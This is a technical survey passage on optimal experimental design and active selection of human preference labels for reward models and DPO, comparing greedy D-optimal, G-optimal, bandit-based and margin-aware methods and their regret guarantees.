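Greedy selection buys the one comparison that raises the log-determinant most, then repeats. Let H be λI plus the information from all labels so far, and let v = √(p(1 − p)) x, so that one new label adds vvᵀ to H. By the formula from Stanford's course, the label raises the log-determinant by log(1 + vᵀH⁻¹v), so the developer can rank pairs by vᵀH⁻¹v without computing any determinants. After each choice, the inverse also has a shortcut:

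(H + vvᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ − (H⁻¹v)(H⁻¹v)ᵀ/(1 + vᵀH⁻¹v)

With 4,096 features, this takes tens of millions of operations, compared with tens of billions for inverting the matrix from scratch. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) saves more time by refitting θ only each time the number of labels doubles, starting at 2, and by scoring a random sample of 256 pairs in each round instead of the whole pool.

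In the thoroughness and tone example, with λ = 1 and the noise factor dropped, greedy selection picks eight thoroughness labels and then alternates between the two types, which reproduces the Bayesian D-optimal design. Greedy selection isn't always optimal, because it never removes a label that later ones make redundant. But each new label adds less to the log-determinant when the developer already has more labels. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use these diminishing returns to show that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain.

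The Frank–Wolfe algorithm computes the budget shares directly, before anyone buys a label. It relies on the derivative from the equivalence theorem: moving a tiny share of the budget to x changes log det M at the rate xᵀM⁻¹x − d, where d is the number of features. Starting from any design with an invertible M, such as equal shares, each step finds the pair with the largest prediction variance g = xᵀM⁻¹x, multiplies all shares by 1 − γ and gives the freed share γ to that pair. The step size that raises the determinant most is

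γ = (g − d)/(d(g − 1))

The algorithm stops when the largest g is close to d, since the theorem then guarantees that the design is close to optimal. Suppose it starts from the A-optimal design, which puts a quarter of the labels on thoroughness. The prediction variances are 4 for thoroughness and 4/3 for tone, and d = 2, so γ = 1/3. The new thoroughness share is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 = 1/2, which is the D-optimal share. This example takes one step, but larger pools take many. Once the algorithm stops, the developer multiplies each share by the total number of labels and rounds the result to a whole number.

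In greedy selection, adding one more label after t labels is the same as taking a Frank–Wolfe step with γ = 1/(t + 1). The main practical difference is that Frank–Wolfe fixes the whole design in advance, whereas greedy selection can update the probabilities p as labels arrive.

Batches complicate both the theory and the practice of greedy selection. Near-identical pairs have near-identical scores, so the highest-scoring pairs can be many versions of one question. Clarke suspected that this happened with Christiano and colleagues' failed selection rule. The remedy is to update H after each pick, before any labels arrive, which is possible because the update requires only x and the current estimate of p. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues do this, while the batch version of Liu and colleagues takes the highest-scoring pairs without updating H between picks. In their simulation with 1,000 labels,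 going from single picks to batches of 100 cut computing time from 1,001 seconds to 18 but increased the determinant of the estimation covariance by about two thirds.

### From reward error to policy regret

These algorithms reduce uncertainty about the reward, and in one case that is enough to guarantee a good policy. Suppose the developer knows every reward difference to within ε. For some prompt, let y* be the truly best response and ŷ the one with the highest fitted reward r̂, which the greedy policy chooses. The policy's loss on this prompt is

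r(y*) − r(ŷ) = {[r(y*) − r(ŷ)] − [r̂(y*) − r̂(ŷ)]} + [r̂(y*) − r̂(ŷ)] ≤ ε + 0

The part in braces is the error in one fitted reward difference, which is at most ε. The last bracket cannot be positive, because no response has a higher fitted reward than ŷ. The greedy policy therefore loses at most ε on any prompt. The argument also works with a KL penalty, because each policy's penalty is the same under the true and fitted rewards and cancels out.

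"Every" has to include the responses that the trained policy will produce, not just those in the pool. If it does, the developer doesn't need to consider which responses the policy will favour.

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument directly. In each round, its method, APO, selects the prompt and pair of responses with the largest √(xᵀH⁻¹x), which is proportional to the width of the confidence interval for their reward difference. Because this is the widest interval in the pool, shrinking it lowers ε for the whole pool. The final policy chooses responses using the average of the θ estimates from all rounds.

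Scheid and colleagues get a similar guarantee from a design that they fix in advance with Frank–Wolfe. They call the method ODPO. Their proof splits the error in a reward difference into two factors:

|xᵀ(θ̂ − θ)| ≤ √(xᵀH⁻¹x) × √((θ̂ − θ)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ))

The second factor measures how far the estimate is from the truth relative to the size of the confidence ellipsoid. It is about √d with high probability, whatever the design. The design affects the first factor, and a G-optimal design reduces its maximum over the pool to about √(d/n) after n labels. The product bounds the regret by about d/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many labels, and so does keeping it constant when the number of features doubles.

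ODPO sends out all the comparisons at once, which suits vendors better than waiting for each answer before sending the next comparison. However, the whole pool must exist beforehand. Scheid and colleagues also consider prompts that arrive one at a time, where each labelled pair must come from the current prompt. If the prompts can arrive in any order, however unfavourable, no selection rule can guarantee that regret shrinks.

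APO requires a lot of computation because it refits θ to all past labels in every round. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) replaces the refit with a single update based on the newest label. This method keeps the same guaranteed rate without storing old labels, and its running time grows in proportion to n instead of slightly faster than n².

### A case in which random prompts fail

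Das and colleagues show with an example that choosing prompts at random can leave a large error. There are N prompts with two responses each. For all but one prompt, x = (1, 0), and for the remaining prompt, x = (−1/2, √3/2). The true parameters are θ = α(1/2, √3/2), so the first response is better by a margin of α/2 on every prompt.

If the budget n is much smaller than N, random sampling will probably miss the odd prompt, and every label will then favour the first response. The best-fitting θ of length at most α is then (α, 0). This θ ranks the responses correctly on the ordinary prompts, but its predicted reward difference on the odd prompt is −α/2, so the policy chooses the worse response there. Das and colleagues set α = 2 log(N − 1) and show that this error occurs with probability at least 1 − 2n/N. With 100,000 prompts and 1,000 labels, the probability is at least 98% and the loss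 on the odd prompt is 11.5.

Choosing the prompt with the widest interval solves the problem almost immediately. After one label on an ordinary prompt, the odd prompt has the widest interval and gets the second label. The best-fitting θ of length at most α is then exactly the true one, unless one of the two labellers gives a very unlikely answer.

How much the failure of random sampling matters depends on how regret is measured. Das and colleagues, like Scheid and colleagues, take the maximum over prompts. In this example, the average loss over all 100,000 prompts is only about 0.0001. The average is the better measure if the odd prompt is a low-stakes request, such as one for a limerick, but the maximum is better if the prompt is about a drug overdose.

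### Ranked lists, labellers and DPO

Other methods change what the developer asks, whom the developer asks, or which model the answers train. Dope, by Mukherjee and colleagues, asks labellers to rank K answers to one question. Instead of a single comparison vector, each list of answers has a matrix A, whose columns are the differences between the feature vectors of every pair of answers. One ranking adds AAᵀ to the information matrix, up to a noise factor that the method omits. The developer finds the proportions of lists that maximise the log-determinant of the information matrix, then samples questions in those proportions. Representing each list by the average of its feature vectors is simpler but performed worse in their tests. The average does not show how much the answers differ, and ranking nearly identical answers provides little information.

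Liu and colleagues choose the labeller together with the conversation. They give each labeller a rationality parameter ρ for each topic, since someone might be reliable on law but not on music. The probability of preferring the first response becomes σ(ρxᵀθ), and one label provides information ρ²p(1 − p)xxᵀ. The most rational labeller is not always the most informative. If the margin xᵀθ is 1, the factor ρ²p(1 − p) is 0.20 for a labeller with ρ = 1, rises to 0.44 at ρ = 2.4 and falls to 0.17 at ρ = 5. A highly rational labeller almost always picks the better response, so the developer learns which response is better but little about how much better it is. The developer first has to estimate ρ from earlier labels.

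They also replace the greedy policy with a pessimistic one, defined as the policy whose lowest reward under any θ in the confidence ellipsoid is highest. In one of their simulations, the greedy policy's regret stayed flat while the error in θ fell. If the error had become small on every response, the regret would have fallen too, so the remaining error must have been large on the responses that the greedy policy chose. The guarantee for the pessimistic policy depends mainly on how well the data cover the best policy's responses, rather than all responses.

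Kveton and colleagues adapt greedy selection to DPO, which has no separate reward model. Their method, ADPO, treats the policy as log-linear, meaning that π(y | q) is proportional to exp(θᵀφ(q, y)), where φ comes from the last hidden layer of the language model. The DPO preference probability is then

p = σ(β(xᵀθ − b))

where b is the difference in the log-probabilities of the two responses under the reference policy. One label provides information β²p(1 − p)xxᵀ, so the developer can use the same scoring rule as before, with θ now describing the policy itself. Unlike most of the other methods, ADPO labels each prompt at most once. Its guarantee therefore requires a pool diverse enough that the remaining pairs are not much less informative than those already used.

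A variant, ADPO+, selects a subset of data that already has labels. In a test with simulated preferences, it needed fewer than 8,192 labels to reduce the largest error to the level that random selection reached with 32,768. But ADPO+ uses all the labels in the dataset to estimate θ before choosing the subset, so it saves computing time but not labelling costs.

### When the agent has to produce the comparisons

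A robot can only show labellers trajectories it has produced, and finding the two policies whose trajectories would be most informative is computationally intractable in general. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues instead draw a reward parameter at random from a normal distribution centred on the current estimate, with a covariance proportional to H⁻¹, and train a policy on that reward. The draws vary most in the directions that the labels have determined least, so the resulting policies tend to try behaviour whose value is still uncertain.

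The algorithm collects pairs of trajectories without asking for labels until the determinant of the information matrix, computed as if every pair had a label, has grown by a fixed factor. It then greedily selects pairs from this batch to label, and may select the same pair more than once. It stops when the determinant reaches the value that one label on every pair would have given, or when it has used as many labels as there are pairs in the batch. On a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, this version did about as well as reinforcement learning with the true reward and needed far fewer labels than the version that labelled every pair.

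This method is designed to keep cumulative regret low, so the policies it tries during training should also be good. Scheid and colleagues regard cumulative regret as the wrong objective for language models, because no one is harmed when a labeller reads two bad responses. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues propose a second variant for developers who care only about the final policy. It centres the random rewards on zero, so the algorithm explores without favouring behaviour that already looks good.

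In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) plan the exploration before collecting any labels. They optimise several policies that write prompts for an image generator, and a user repeatedly picks the best of the resulting images. There are too many possible prompts to enumerate, so they optimise how often the policies reach each state, which makes the problem convex when the states are discrete. The method works with A-, D- and V-optimality, the last of which minimises the average prediction variance. It avoids guessing θ by treating all K options in a question as equally likely to win.

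### What the guaranteed rates leave out

The table compares the guarantees, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. Here κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) over all comparisons in the pool and all θ that the developer considers possible.

| Source | Quantity with an upper bound | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Regret on the worst prompt | d√(κ/n) |
| Scheid and colleagues | Regret on the worst prompt | d/√n |
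| Li and colleagues | Average regret | d√(κ/n) |
| Liu and colleagues | Average regret of the pessimistic policy | √(d/n) times a coverage term |
| Kveton and colleagues | Largest error in a DPO reward difference | d/√n |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Squared error on the worst list, for fixed K | d²/n |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Regret of the final policy (second variant) | √(κd³/n) |

Scheid and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, d/√n, so no selection rule can have a better rate on the hardest problems. However, the two bounds have very different constants. With 16 features and 100,000 labels, the upper bound on expected regret is about 5.6 and the lower bound is about 0.00009. Their assumptions already limit regret to at most 2, so the upper bound is uninformative at this budget.

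The factor κ can make the guarantees much weaker. It is 4 if every comparison is a tie, about 21 if labellers agree at most 95% of the time, and about 1,000 if they agree 99.9% of the time on some pair. The number of labels needed for a given guarantee grows in proportion to κ, so adding one very lopsided pair to the pool can multiply the apparent requirement by 50, even though the policy will hardly ever get that pair wrong. Das et al. and Li et al. both believe that the dependence on κ is unavoidable for regret measured in units of reward. Scheid et al.'s rate has no κ because they assume that no margin exceeds 2, which means that labellers never agree more than 88% of the time.

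Experiments have given mixed results on how much data these methods save. In a test on film reviews with GPT-2, Das and colleagues found that a reward model trained on the 5% of the data that APO chose was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. In tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, Dope needed 150 simulated rankings of chatbot answers to match what APO achieved with 500. But Liu and colleagues found APO worse than random selection. They used reward models to choose among responses in a dataset with human scores, and the chosen responses averaged 66.2 points with APO, 68.7 with random selection and 69.7 with their own method. Li and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B with 6,400 labels and measured accuracy of 69.5% with random selection, 69.8% with APO's rule and 70.4% with their own method. Kveton and colleagues found that no method was clearly more accurate on two language models, which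 they attribute to the many near ties in the data.

The number of features may explain part of the difference. Mukherjee and colleagues compressed their text embeddings to only 100 features for the chatbot test. Li and colleagues used 4,096 features with 6,400 labels, which gives d/√n = 51, far outside the range where the theory gives a useful guarantee.

Even a tight bound on regret would not show whether the labels were necessary. Suppose one response to a prompt is better than nine others by at least 4, and the developer knows every reward difference to within 1. The policy already chooses the best response, so its regret on this prompt is zero. An algorithm that looks for the widest interval may still request labels on any of the 45 pairs, including pairs of bad responses. Each label tightens the bound but cannot reduce the regret. An algorithm can also waste labels on near ties. If only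 two responses could be the best and their rewards differ by 0.01, choosing the wrong one adds only 0.01 to regret, but finding out which is better takes roughly 10,000 times as many labels as it would if they differed by 1. Margin-aware designs avoid some of this waste by concentrating on pairs whose order is still uncertain and affects the final choice.

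## Finding the best response versus estimating every reward

A rule that always chooses the pair with the widest interval for labelling can keep requesting labels after the policy's choice is settled. Research on bandit problems offers ways to avoid this. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees a noisy reward for it. In a linear bandit, the expected reward is a weighted sum of the option's features, so sampling one option also provides information about the others. In a duelling bandit, the learner picks two options and sees only which one wins, as with preference labels.

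### Three tasks that need different samples

Suppose a prompt has ten candidate responses. A learner could try to estimate all ten rewards, which is what G-optimality is for. It could try to find the best response and ignore how bad the others are, which is called best-arm identification. Or it could try to lose as little value as possible while it learns, which means keeping cumulative regret low.

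Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, illustrate the difference with two kinds of product test. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient who gets the worse treatment is harmed, so cumulative regret matters. A cosmetics company testing face creams cares only about the cream it finally sells. They call the loss from that final choice simple regret, which is the same as policy regret when the policy gives one response and there is no KL penalty. A developer who pays labellers is in the cosmetics company's position, while one who learns from the responses shown to real users is closer to the medical trial.

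An algorithm with low cumulative regret can't also be the best at making the final choice, at least when there are many samples. Good algorithms for cumulative regret, such as UCB (upper confidence bound), pick the option with the highest plausible reward and give each apparently inferior option only about log n of the n samples. An unlucky start can make the best option look inferior. If that option succeeds half the time and gets only 5 log n samples, the chance that all of them are failures is about n^(−3.5). If ten options share the samples equally, the chance is 0.5^(n/10), which shrinks far faster. Bubeck and colleagues prove a general result for three or more options, that a smaller guaranteed cumulative regret means a larger lower bound on simple regret, the expected loss from the final choice. Simple regret falls at best like a power of n with UCB, but exponentially with equal sampling.

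They also show that the ranking can be reversed for small or moderate n, because equal sampling uses most of its budget on options that are obviously bad. An algorithm designed for the final choice can avoid both problems. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes one called Successive Rejects, which divides the budget into phases and drops the worst-looking option after each. Its simple regret falls exponentially, at a rate that depends on the sum of 1/Δ² over the inferior options, where Δ is an option's margin below the best. An option with a margin of 1 adds 1 to this sum, and one with a margin of 0.1 adds 100.

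### Why a bad option can be worth sampling

Successive Rejects stops sampling an option once it looks bad. In a linear bandit this can be a mistake, as Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014), in *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, show with an example. Here it is with slightly different numbers. There are three options:

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (cos 0.1, sin 0.1) ≈ (0.995, 0.100)

The true weights are θ = (2, 0), so the rewards are 2 for A, 0 for B and 1.99 for C. Each sample of an option shows its reward plus noise with variance 1. A few samples are enough to rule out B, but A and C differ by only 0.01.

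The obvious plan is to sample A and C equally often. Each average then has a variance of 2/n, so the estimated difference has a variance of 4/n. But the feature vectors of A and C are so similar that their difference can be written with very small coefficients:

A − C ≈ 0.005 × A − 0.0998 × B

The learner can therefore estimate the difference from samples of A and B, which multiplies the noise in A's average by only 0.005 and the noise in B's by only 0.0998. By Elfving's method, the c-optimal shares are proportional to these two multipliers, so 95% of the samples go to B, 5% to A and none to C. The variance is (0.005 + 0.0998)²/n, or about 0.011/n, roughly 360 times smaller than with the obvious plan.

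This works because A and C differ almost entirely in the second feature. C would be better than A if the second weight were above 0.1 instead of 0, and each sample of B measures that weight directly.

| Design | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Variance of the estimated difference between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two good options | 50% | 0% | 50% | 4/n |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.030/n |
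| G-optimal | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.020/n |
| c-optimal | 5% | 95% | 0% | 0.011/n |

Preference labels already measure differences, so the example has to be adapted. If labellers compared A with C directly, with the same noise per label, the variance would be 1/n. The counterpart of option B is a pair of responses, perhaps to another prompt, that differ by a full unit in the second feature. Suppose the two best answers to a medical question differ slightly in how cautious they are. The developer may learn more about which is better from a pair in which one answer is very cautious and the other is not. This indirect approach relies on the linear model, in particular on the assumption that caution has the same weight in both pairs. If labellers value caution more in some questions than in others, the indirect estimate is biased, however small its variance, while the direct comparison is still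 valid.

### Designs for finding the best option

The learner does not know in advance that A and C are the two to compare. Soare and colleagues start from the fact that choosing the best option requires only the differences between options. Let Y be the set of all differences between two options. Their XY-allocation chooses the design that solves

minimise, over designs, the maximum over y in Y of yᵀM⁻¹y

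G-optimality has the same form but uses the options' feature vectors instead of the differences between them. A feature that all options share equally, such as correct spelling, affects the G-optimality criterion but cancels out of every difference, so XY-allocation can be better than G-optimality by an arbitrarily large factor.

In the three-option example, however, XY-allocation gives the same design as G-optimality. The hardest difference to estimate is the one between A and B, so the samples are split equally between those two, although A is better by 2 and a rough estimate would do. The ideal design takes the margins into account:

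minimise, over designs, the maximum over y of yᵀM⁻¹y/(yᵀθ)²

Here y ranges over the differences between the best option and each of the others. The criterion divides by the squared margin, so a difference of 2 can have 40,000 times the variance of a difference of 0.01. In the example, this leads to the c-optimal design, with 95% of the samples on B.

The ideal design depends on θ, so a real algorithm has to approach it in stages. Fiez, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits*, do this with an algorithm called RAGE:

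1. Start with every option as a candidate.
2. Compute the XY-allocation for the differences between the remaining candidates.
3. Take enough samples to estimate each of these differences to within a target error.
4. Remove every candidate that trails another by more than the target error.
5. Halve the target error and return to step 2, until one candidate is left.

For a fixed set of differences, each round needs four times as many samples as the one before. But the set shrinks, and in later rounds the design can focus on the few directions that separate the remaining candidates. It can still use samples of options that have already been eliminated, as with B in the example.

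If an algorithm revises its design after every sample, its choice of samples depends on the noise in earlier ones. Confidence intervals that allow for this are wider by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of features. Soare and colleagues, whose adaptive method is similar to RAGE, therefore fix the design within each phase and use only that phase's samples for the estimate. They simulated their version of the example with an angle of 0.01 and between 2 and 10 features. Their phased method needed hardly any more samples as features were added. G-optimality and fixed XY-allocation needed increasingly more, because those designs estimate every feature equally well. The method that adapted after every sample did no better than those two designs.

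Fiez and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the average number of samples needed. For any algorithm that finds the best option with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever θ is, the bound is log(1/(2.4δ)) times the minimum value of the margin-weighted criterion. In the three-option example that minimum is 110, so at 95% confidence the bound is about 230 samples. A learner that could sample only A and C would need at least 85,000. RAGE matches the bound up to logarithmic factors, while a design fixed in advance can need d times as many samples. *Optimal Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2020) presents a later algorithm whose sample complexity matches the bound.

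A learner sometimes has to choose among options that differ from the ones it can sample. Fiez and colleagues call this a transductive problem and give the example of a bartender who pours a customer several cheap whiskies to work out which expensive one to recommend. In drug discovery, a laboratory may learn from testing doses that no doctor could prescribe. The design still minimises the largest yᵀM⁻¹y, but M comes from the options that can be sampled and Y from the options that can be chosen.

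Poor coverage puts a developer in the same position. Transductive design helps by selecting the available pairs most useful for judging the trained policy's responses, but it requires every difference in Y to be a weighted sum of vectors that can be sampled. If the trained policy starts inserting fake citations and no labelled pair differs in that feature, no design can estimate the feature's weight.

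### Optimism stops sampling too early

Each sample of B in the example adds 2 to cumulative regret, because B is worse than A by that amount. Sampling B can still lower the total. In *The End of Optimism?*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) study a similar set of options: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1 − ε, aε), with θ = (1, 0) and a small ε. They show that the lowest cumulative regret any reliable algorithm can achieve in the long run is about 2a² log n. Without B, it rises to (2/ε) log n. With a = 2 and ε = 0.01, these are 8 log n and 200 log n, so including B reduces the lowest achievable regret by a factor of 25.

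Standard bandit algorithms sample B too rarely. Optimistic algorithms such as UCB pick the option whose reward could plausibly be highest. After a number of samples proportional to log n, even the highest plausible estimate of B's reward is below A's, and the algorithm stops sampling B. It then has to sample C to tell A and C apart, which takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², each adding ε to the regret. Thompson sampling draws a θ at random from the current uncertainty and picks the best option under that draw. It also samples B too rarely, because B is almost never the best option under any draw. If a is large enough, the early samples of B aren't enough to tell A and C apart, and as ε shrinks, both methods' regret exceeds the optimum by an arbitrarily large factor.

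The result is asymptotic, but the effect also appears in finite simulations. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) tests several algorithms on these three options with a = 2. The linear versions of UCB and Thompson sampling had much higher regret than methods that weigh an option's estimated loss against how much is still unknown about it.

With paid labellers, B costs no more than any other option, so a developer has even less reason to avoid it. Rules that try to find the best response by comparing only those likely to be good can, like optimism, miss the most useful evidence if it comes from responses that no one would deploy.

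### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

Bandit algorithms normally see a reward after every choice. With human feedback, the learner can choose a response without asking for a label, so it can also try to keep the number of labels low. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, treat regret and the number of queries as two goals and prove a nearly optimal trade-off between them. Their algorithm samples pairs of reward models from a distribution that reflects its current uncertainty. It asks for a label only if the paired models disagree enough, on average, about the reward difference between two trajectories. One trajectory comes from the latest policy and the other from the previous one, because an almost deterministic policy would otherwise be compared with a near copy of itself.

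*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) uses a duelling bandit with prompts. For each prompt, its algorithm APPO (distinct from APO) draws one response at random and picks the response that could plausibly beat it by the most. It then computes √(xᵀH⁻¹x) for this pair. If the value is below a threshold Γ, APPO uses the picked response without asking for a label. Otherwise, it asks for a label and updates the policy.

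The number of labels stays bounded no matter how many prompts arrive. Each label on a pair with uncertainty above Γ adds at least a fixed amount of information, so there can be only about d/Γ² such labels. Let Δ be the smallest non-zero margin between the best response and any other, over all prompts. If Γ is proportional to Δ/√d, the remaining errors are too small to make the algorithm prefer a worse response. The number of labels is then at most about d²/Δ², and the cumulative regret at most about d²/Δ.

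The weak point is Δ, because a near tie on a single prompt can make Δ tiny and the bound on the number of labels enormous. The algorithm also needs a value for Δ in advance. When Δ is unknown, Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values, but this could use up labels.

ADPO is a simpler method for language models. It collects a label only if the model's predicted reward difference between two responses is below 1.5, meaning that the model gives neither response more than an 82% chance of winning. For other pairs, the model trains on its own prediction as if it were a label. The theory does not cover this version. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, ADPO averaged 59.01 over six benchmarks using 32,000 labels, while ordinary DPO averaged 58.66 using 62,000.

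Most of that difference comes from one benchmark. ADPO gained 3.6 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but did worse than DPO on the mathematics benchmark GSM8k, on MMLU and on Winogrande. Its average over the five benchmarks other than TruthfulQA was about 0.3 points lower than DPO's. The choice of pairs seems to matter less than training on predicted labels. Without predicted labels, the method scored at most 58.50 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels, slightly below the 58.60 that ordinary DPO reached after 35,700.

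### Putting every pair in the right order

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, set a goal between estimating every reward and finding the best response. They want the reward model to predict correctly which response is better in each pair in the pool. This requires the correct sign of xᵀθ, but not the correct size.

When the goal is to find the best response, the location of a confidence interval matters as well as its width. Suppose the interval for one pair's reward difference runs from 1 to 5, and the interval for another pair's runs from −0.2 to 0.6. D- and G-optimality depend only on the widths of such intervals, so a rule that picks the widest interval would label the first pair. But that interval is entirely above zero, so the order of the two responses is already known. The second pair's interval is much narrower but includes zero, so more labels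 could settle which response is better.

If θ were known, the best design for this purpose would be the one that solves

minimise, over designs, the maximum over x in the pool of xᵀM⁻¹x/(xᵀθ)²

The numerator is the G-criterion, with the factor p(1 − p) included in M. The denominator is the squared margin, as in best-arm identification, but the maximum is over all labelled pairs rather than the differences between the best option and its rivals. Suppose the pool has two unrelated comparisons, with margins of 1 and 0.1. G-optimality would divide the labels about equally between them, while the margin-weighted design would put about 99% on the comparison with the smaller margin.

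Since θ is unknown, Zhao and Jun's main algorithm works in rounds, starting with a warm-up sample from a G-optimal design. In each round it computes a new design for the pairs whose order is still uncertain, collects the labels, removes the pairs whose estimated margin exceeds the current precision, and halves that precision. After the last round, it collects a second label for every question asked in these rounds and fits the final reward model only to the new labels. It needs new labels because the confidence bound is valid only if the choice of pairs did not depend on the labels used in the fit.

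The guarantee depends on the margins in the pool, unlike the worst-case guarantees of earlier methods. Its leading term is the minimum value of the margin-weighted criterion, up to logarithmic factors. Zhao and Jun prove that this minimum is at most 1/(8κ) times a lower bound for all reliable methods, where κ is p(1 − p) for the largest margin in the pool. This factor is about 3 if the largest margin is 3, and about 19 if it is 5.

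The other terms can be much larger in practice. For 15 features, 100 pairs and 95% confidence, the formula for the warm-up alone gives more than four million labels, although the version Zhao and Jun tested used 75.

They also propose a greedy rule that needs no warm-up. It labels the pair with the largest value of

half the width of the interval − |estimated margin|

This is 2 − 3 = −1 for the interval from 1 to 5 and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for the interval from −0.2 to 0.6, so the rule picks the second pair. A positive value means the interval includes zero. The rule combines searching for wide intervals with uncertainty sampling, an older method that labels the pair with the smallest estimated margin.

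Zhao and Jun compare the greedy rule with the widest-interval rule of Das and colleagues on a pool of d unrelated pairs, where one hard pair has a margin of ε and the rest have a margin of 1. The number of labels needed to settle a pair's order is proportional to one over its squared margin. The widest-interval rule labels all pairs about equally often until the hard one is settled, which takes about d/ε² labels. The greedy rule stops labeling each easy pair once its order is known, so it needs only about d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the widest-interval rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

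A developer who cares about the policy might not want to collect even the 200 preferences, since about half of them are used to settle a near tie between two responses to one prompt, where choosing the wrong one would lose only 0.1.

### Tests on real and simulated preferences

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, which contains human comparisons of chatbot responses. They trained only a linear layer on features from a small, fixed language model, Gemma 2, and added labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, models trained on pairs chosen by the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained on pairs chosen by random selection, uncertainty sampling, APO, D-optimality or selective sampling, which goes through the pairs in random order and labels the first one that looks uncertain. D-optimality did well at first but then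 improved little. Uncertainty sampling began slowly but almost caught up.

Zhao and Jun then tested whether the reward models could pick good responses. For each of 1,000 new prompts, another language model wrote eight responses and the trained reward model picked one. Two larger reward models served as judges. Zhao and Jun report the improvement over each competing method as a percentage of what that method gained over picking a response at random. The greedy rule did better than all five methods, with both judges and at three label budgets. The gains over D-optimality were smaller than those over selective sampling, and some confidence intervals included zero. This test therefore supports adding the interval's location to D-optimality less strongly than the 50-fold saving in the constructed pool would suggest, and it relies on automated judges.

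The simulated test used the round-based algorithm on 100 pairs with 15 features. Sixty pairs were easy, with margins from 0.61 to 1. The other forty were hard, with margins below 0.1. Apart from these small margins, the hard pairs all pointed along one shared direction, so they differed mainly in size and sign. A pair counts as certified if its estimated margin exceeds its estimated uncertainty. After about 10,000 labels, and again after about 20,000, the algorithm had certified more pairs than any of the five competing methods. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest because it used most of its labels on the hard pairs. Since these share a direction, the labels provided little information about the easy pairs, whose intervals stayed wide.

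The algorithm is designed to improve a quantity close to certification, so this test favours it. A reward model can rank an easy pair correctly without being certain, and the certified share does not count that as a success.

### Does the order of the losing responses matter?

Das and colleagues judge a reward model by the loss from choosing the response it ranks highest. One of Zhao and Jun's two objections to this best-response gap is that existing analyses based on it take the worst prompt and give only worst-case guarantees. This objection applies to those analyses, not to the measure itself, since Soare and colleagues and Fiez and colleagues prove guarantees for finding the best option that depend on the margins.

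Zhao and Jun's other reason is that the gap doesn't reflect how well the reward model distinguishes among responses below the best one. If a prompt has three responses and the model correctly identifies the best, the gap is zero even if the model can't tell the second from the third. They think a reward model should capture the relative quality of all responses, not just identify the best.

How much this matters for the policy depends on the KL penalty. Suppose the three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and are equally likely under the reference policy. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. A reward model that swaps the second and third causes a policy regret of 0.15, compared with 0.42 for one that swaps the first and second. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy almost always gives the best response. Swapping the second and third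 causes a regret of less than 0.0001, while swapping the first and second causes a regret of almost 1.

When there is a penalty, ordering the responses correctly is not enough either, because the optimal policy's probabilities depend on the sizes of the reward differences as well as their signs. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it, and suggest looking for a design criterion that targets the final result directly.

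## Weighting reward errors by their effect on the policy

When training includes a KL penalty, we can derive a design criterion that weights each possible error in θ by the regret it would cause in the trained policy.

### From a reward error to lost value

Han and colleagues start from an exact identity. Substituting DPO's expression for the reward, with π\* as the policy, into the objective J gives, for any policy π,

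J(π) = β E[log Z(q)] − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero at π\*. The regret of the trained policy π̂ is therefore

J(π\*) − J(π̂) = β KL(π̂ ‖ π\*)

Now let δ = θ̂ − θ be the error in the reward parameters, and assume that π̂ is the optimal policy for the fitted reward. For two nearby policies of this form, the divergence is approximately quadratic in the difference between their parameters, which gives

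regret ≈ δᵀWδ, where W = (1/2β) E[Cov(φ(q, y))]

The covariance is taken over the optimal policy's responses to one prompt, then averaged over prompts. There is no linear term because J has its maximum at π\*, where a small change in the policy has no first-order effect. Suppose a prompt has two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with a true reward difference of 1 and β = 1. Overestimating the difference by 0.2 causes a regret of 0.0037. Overestimating it by 0.4 causes a regret of 0.0137, nearly four times as much.

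W is the policy-sensitivity matrix. An error in direction v matters in proportion to how much vᵀφ varies among the responses the policy might give to the same prompt. If those responses all have the same tone, an error in the tone weight changes their rewards by the same amount, so the policy does not change.

After n labels the covariance of δ is about M⁻¹/n, so the expected regret is

E[δᵀWδ] ≈ trace(WM⁻¹)/n

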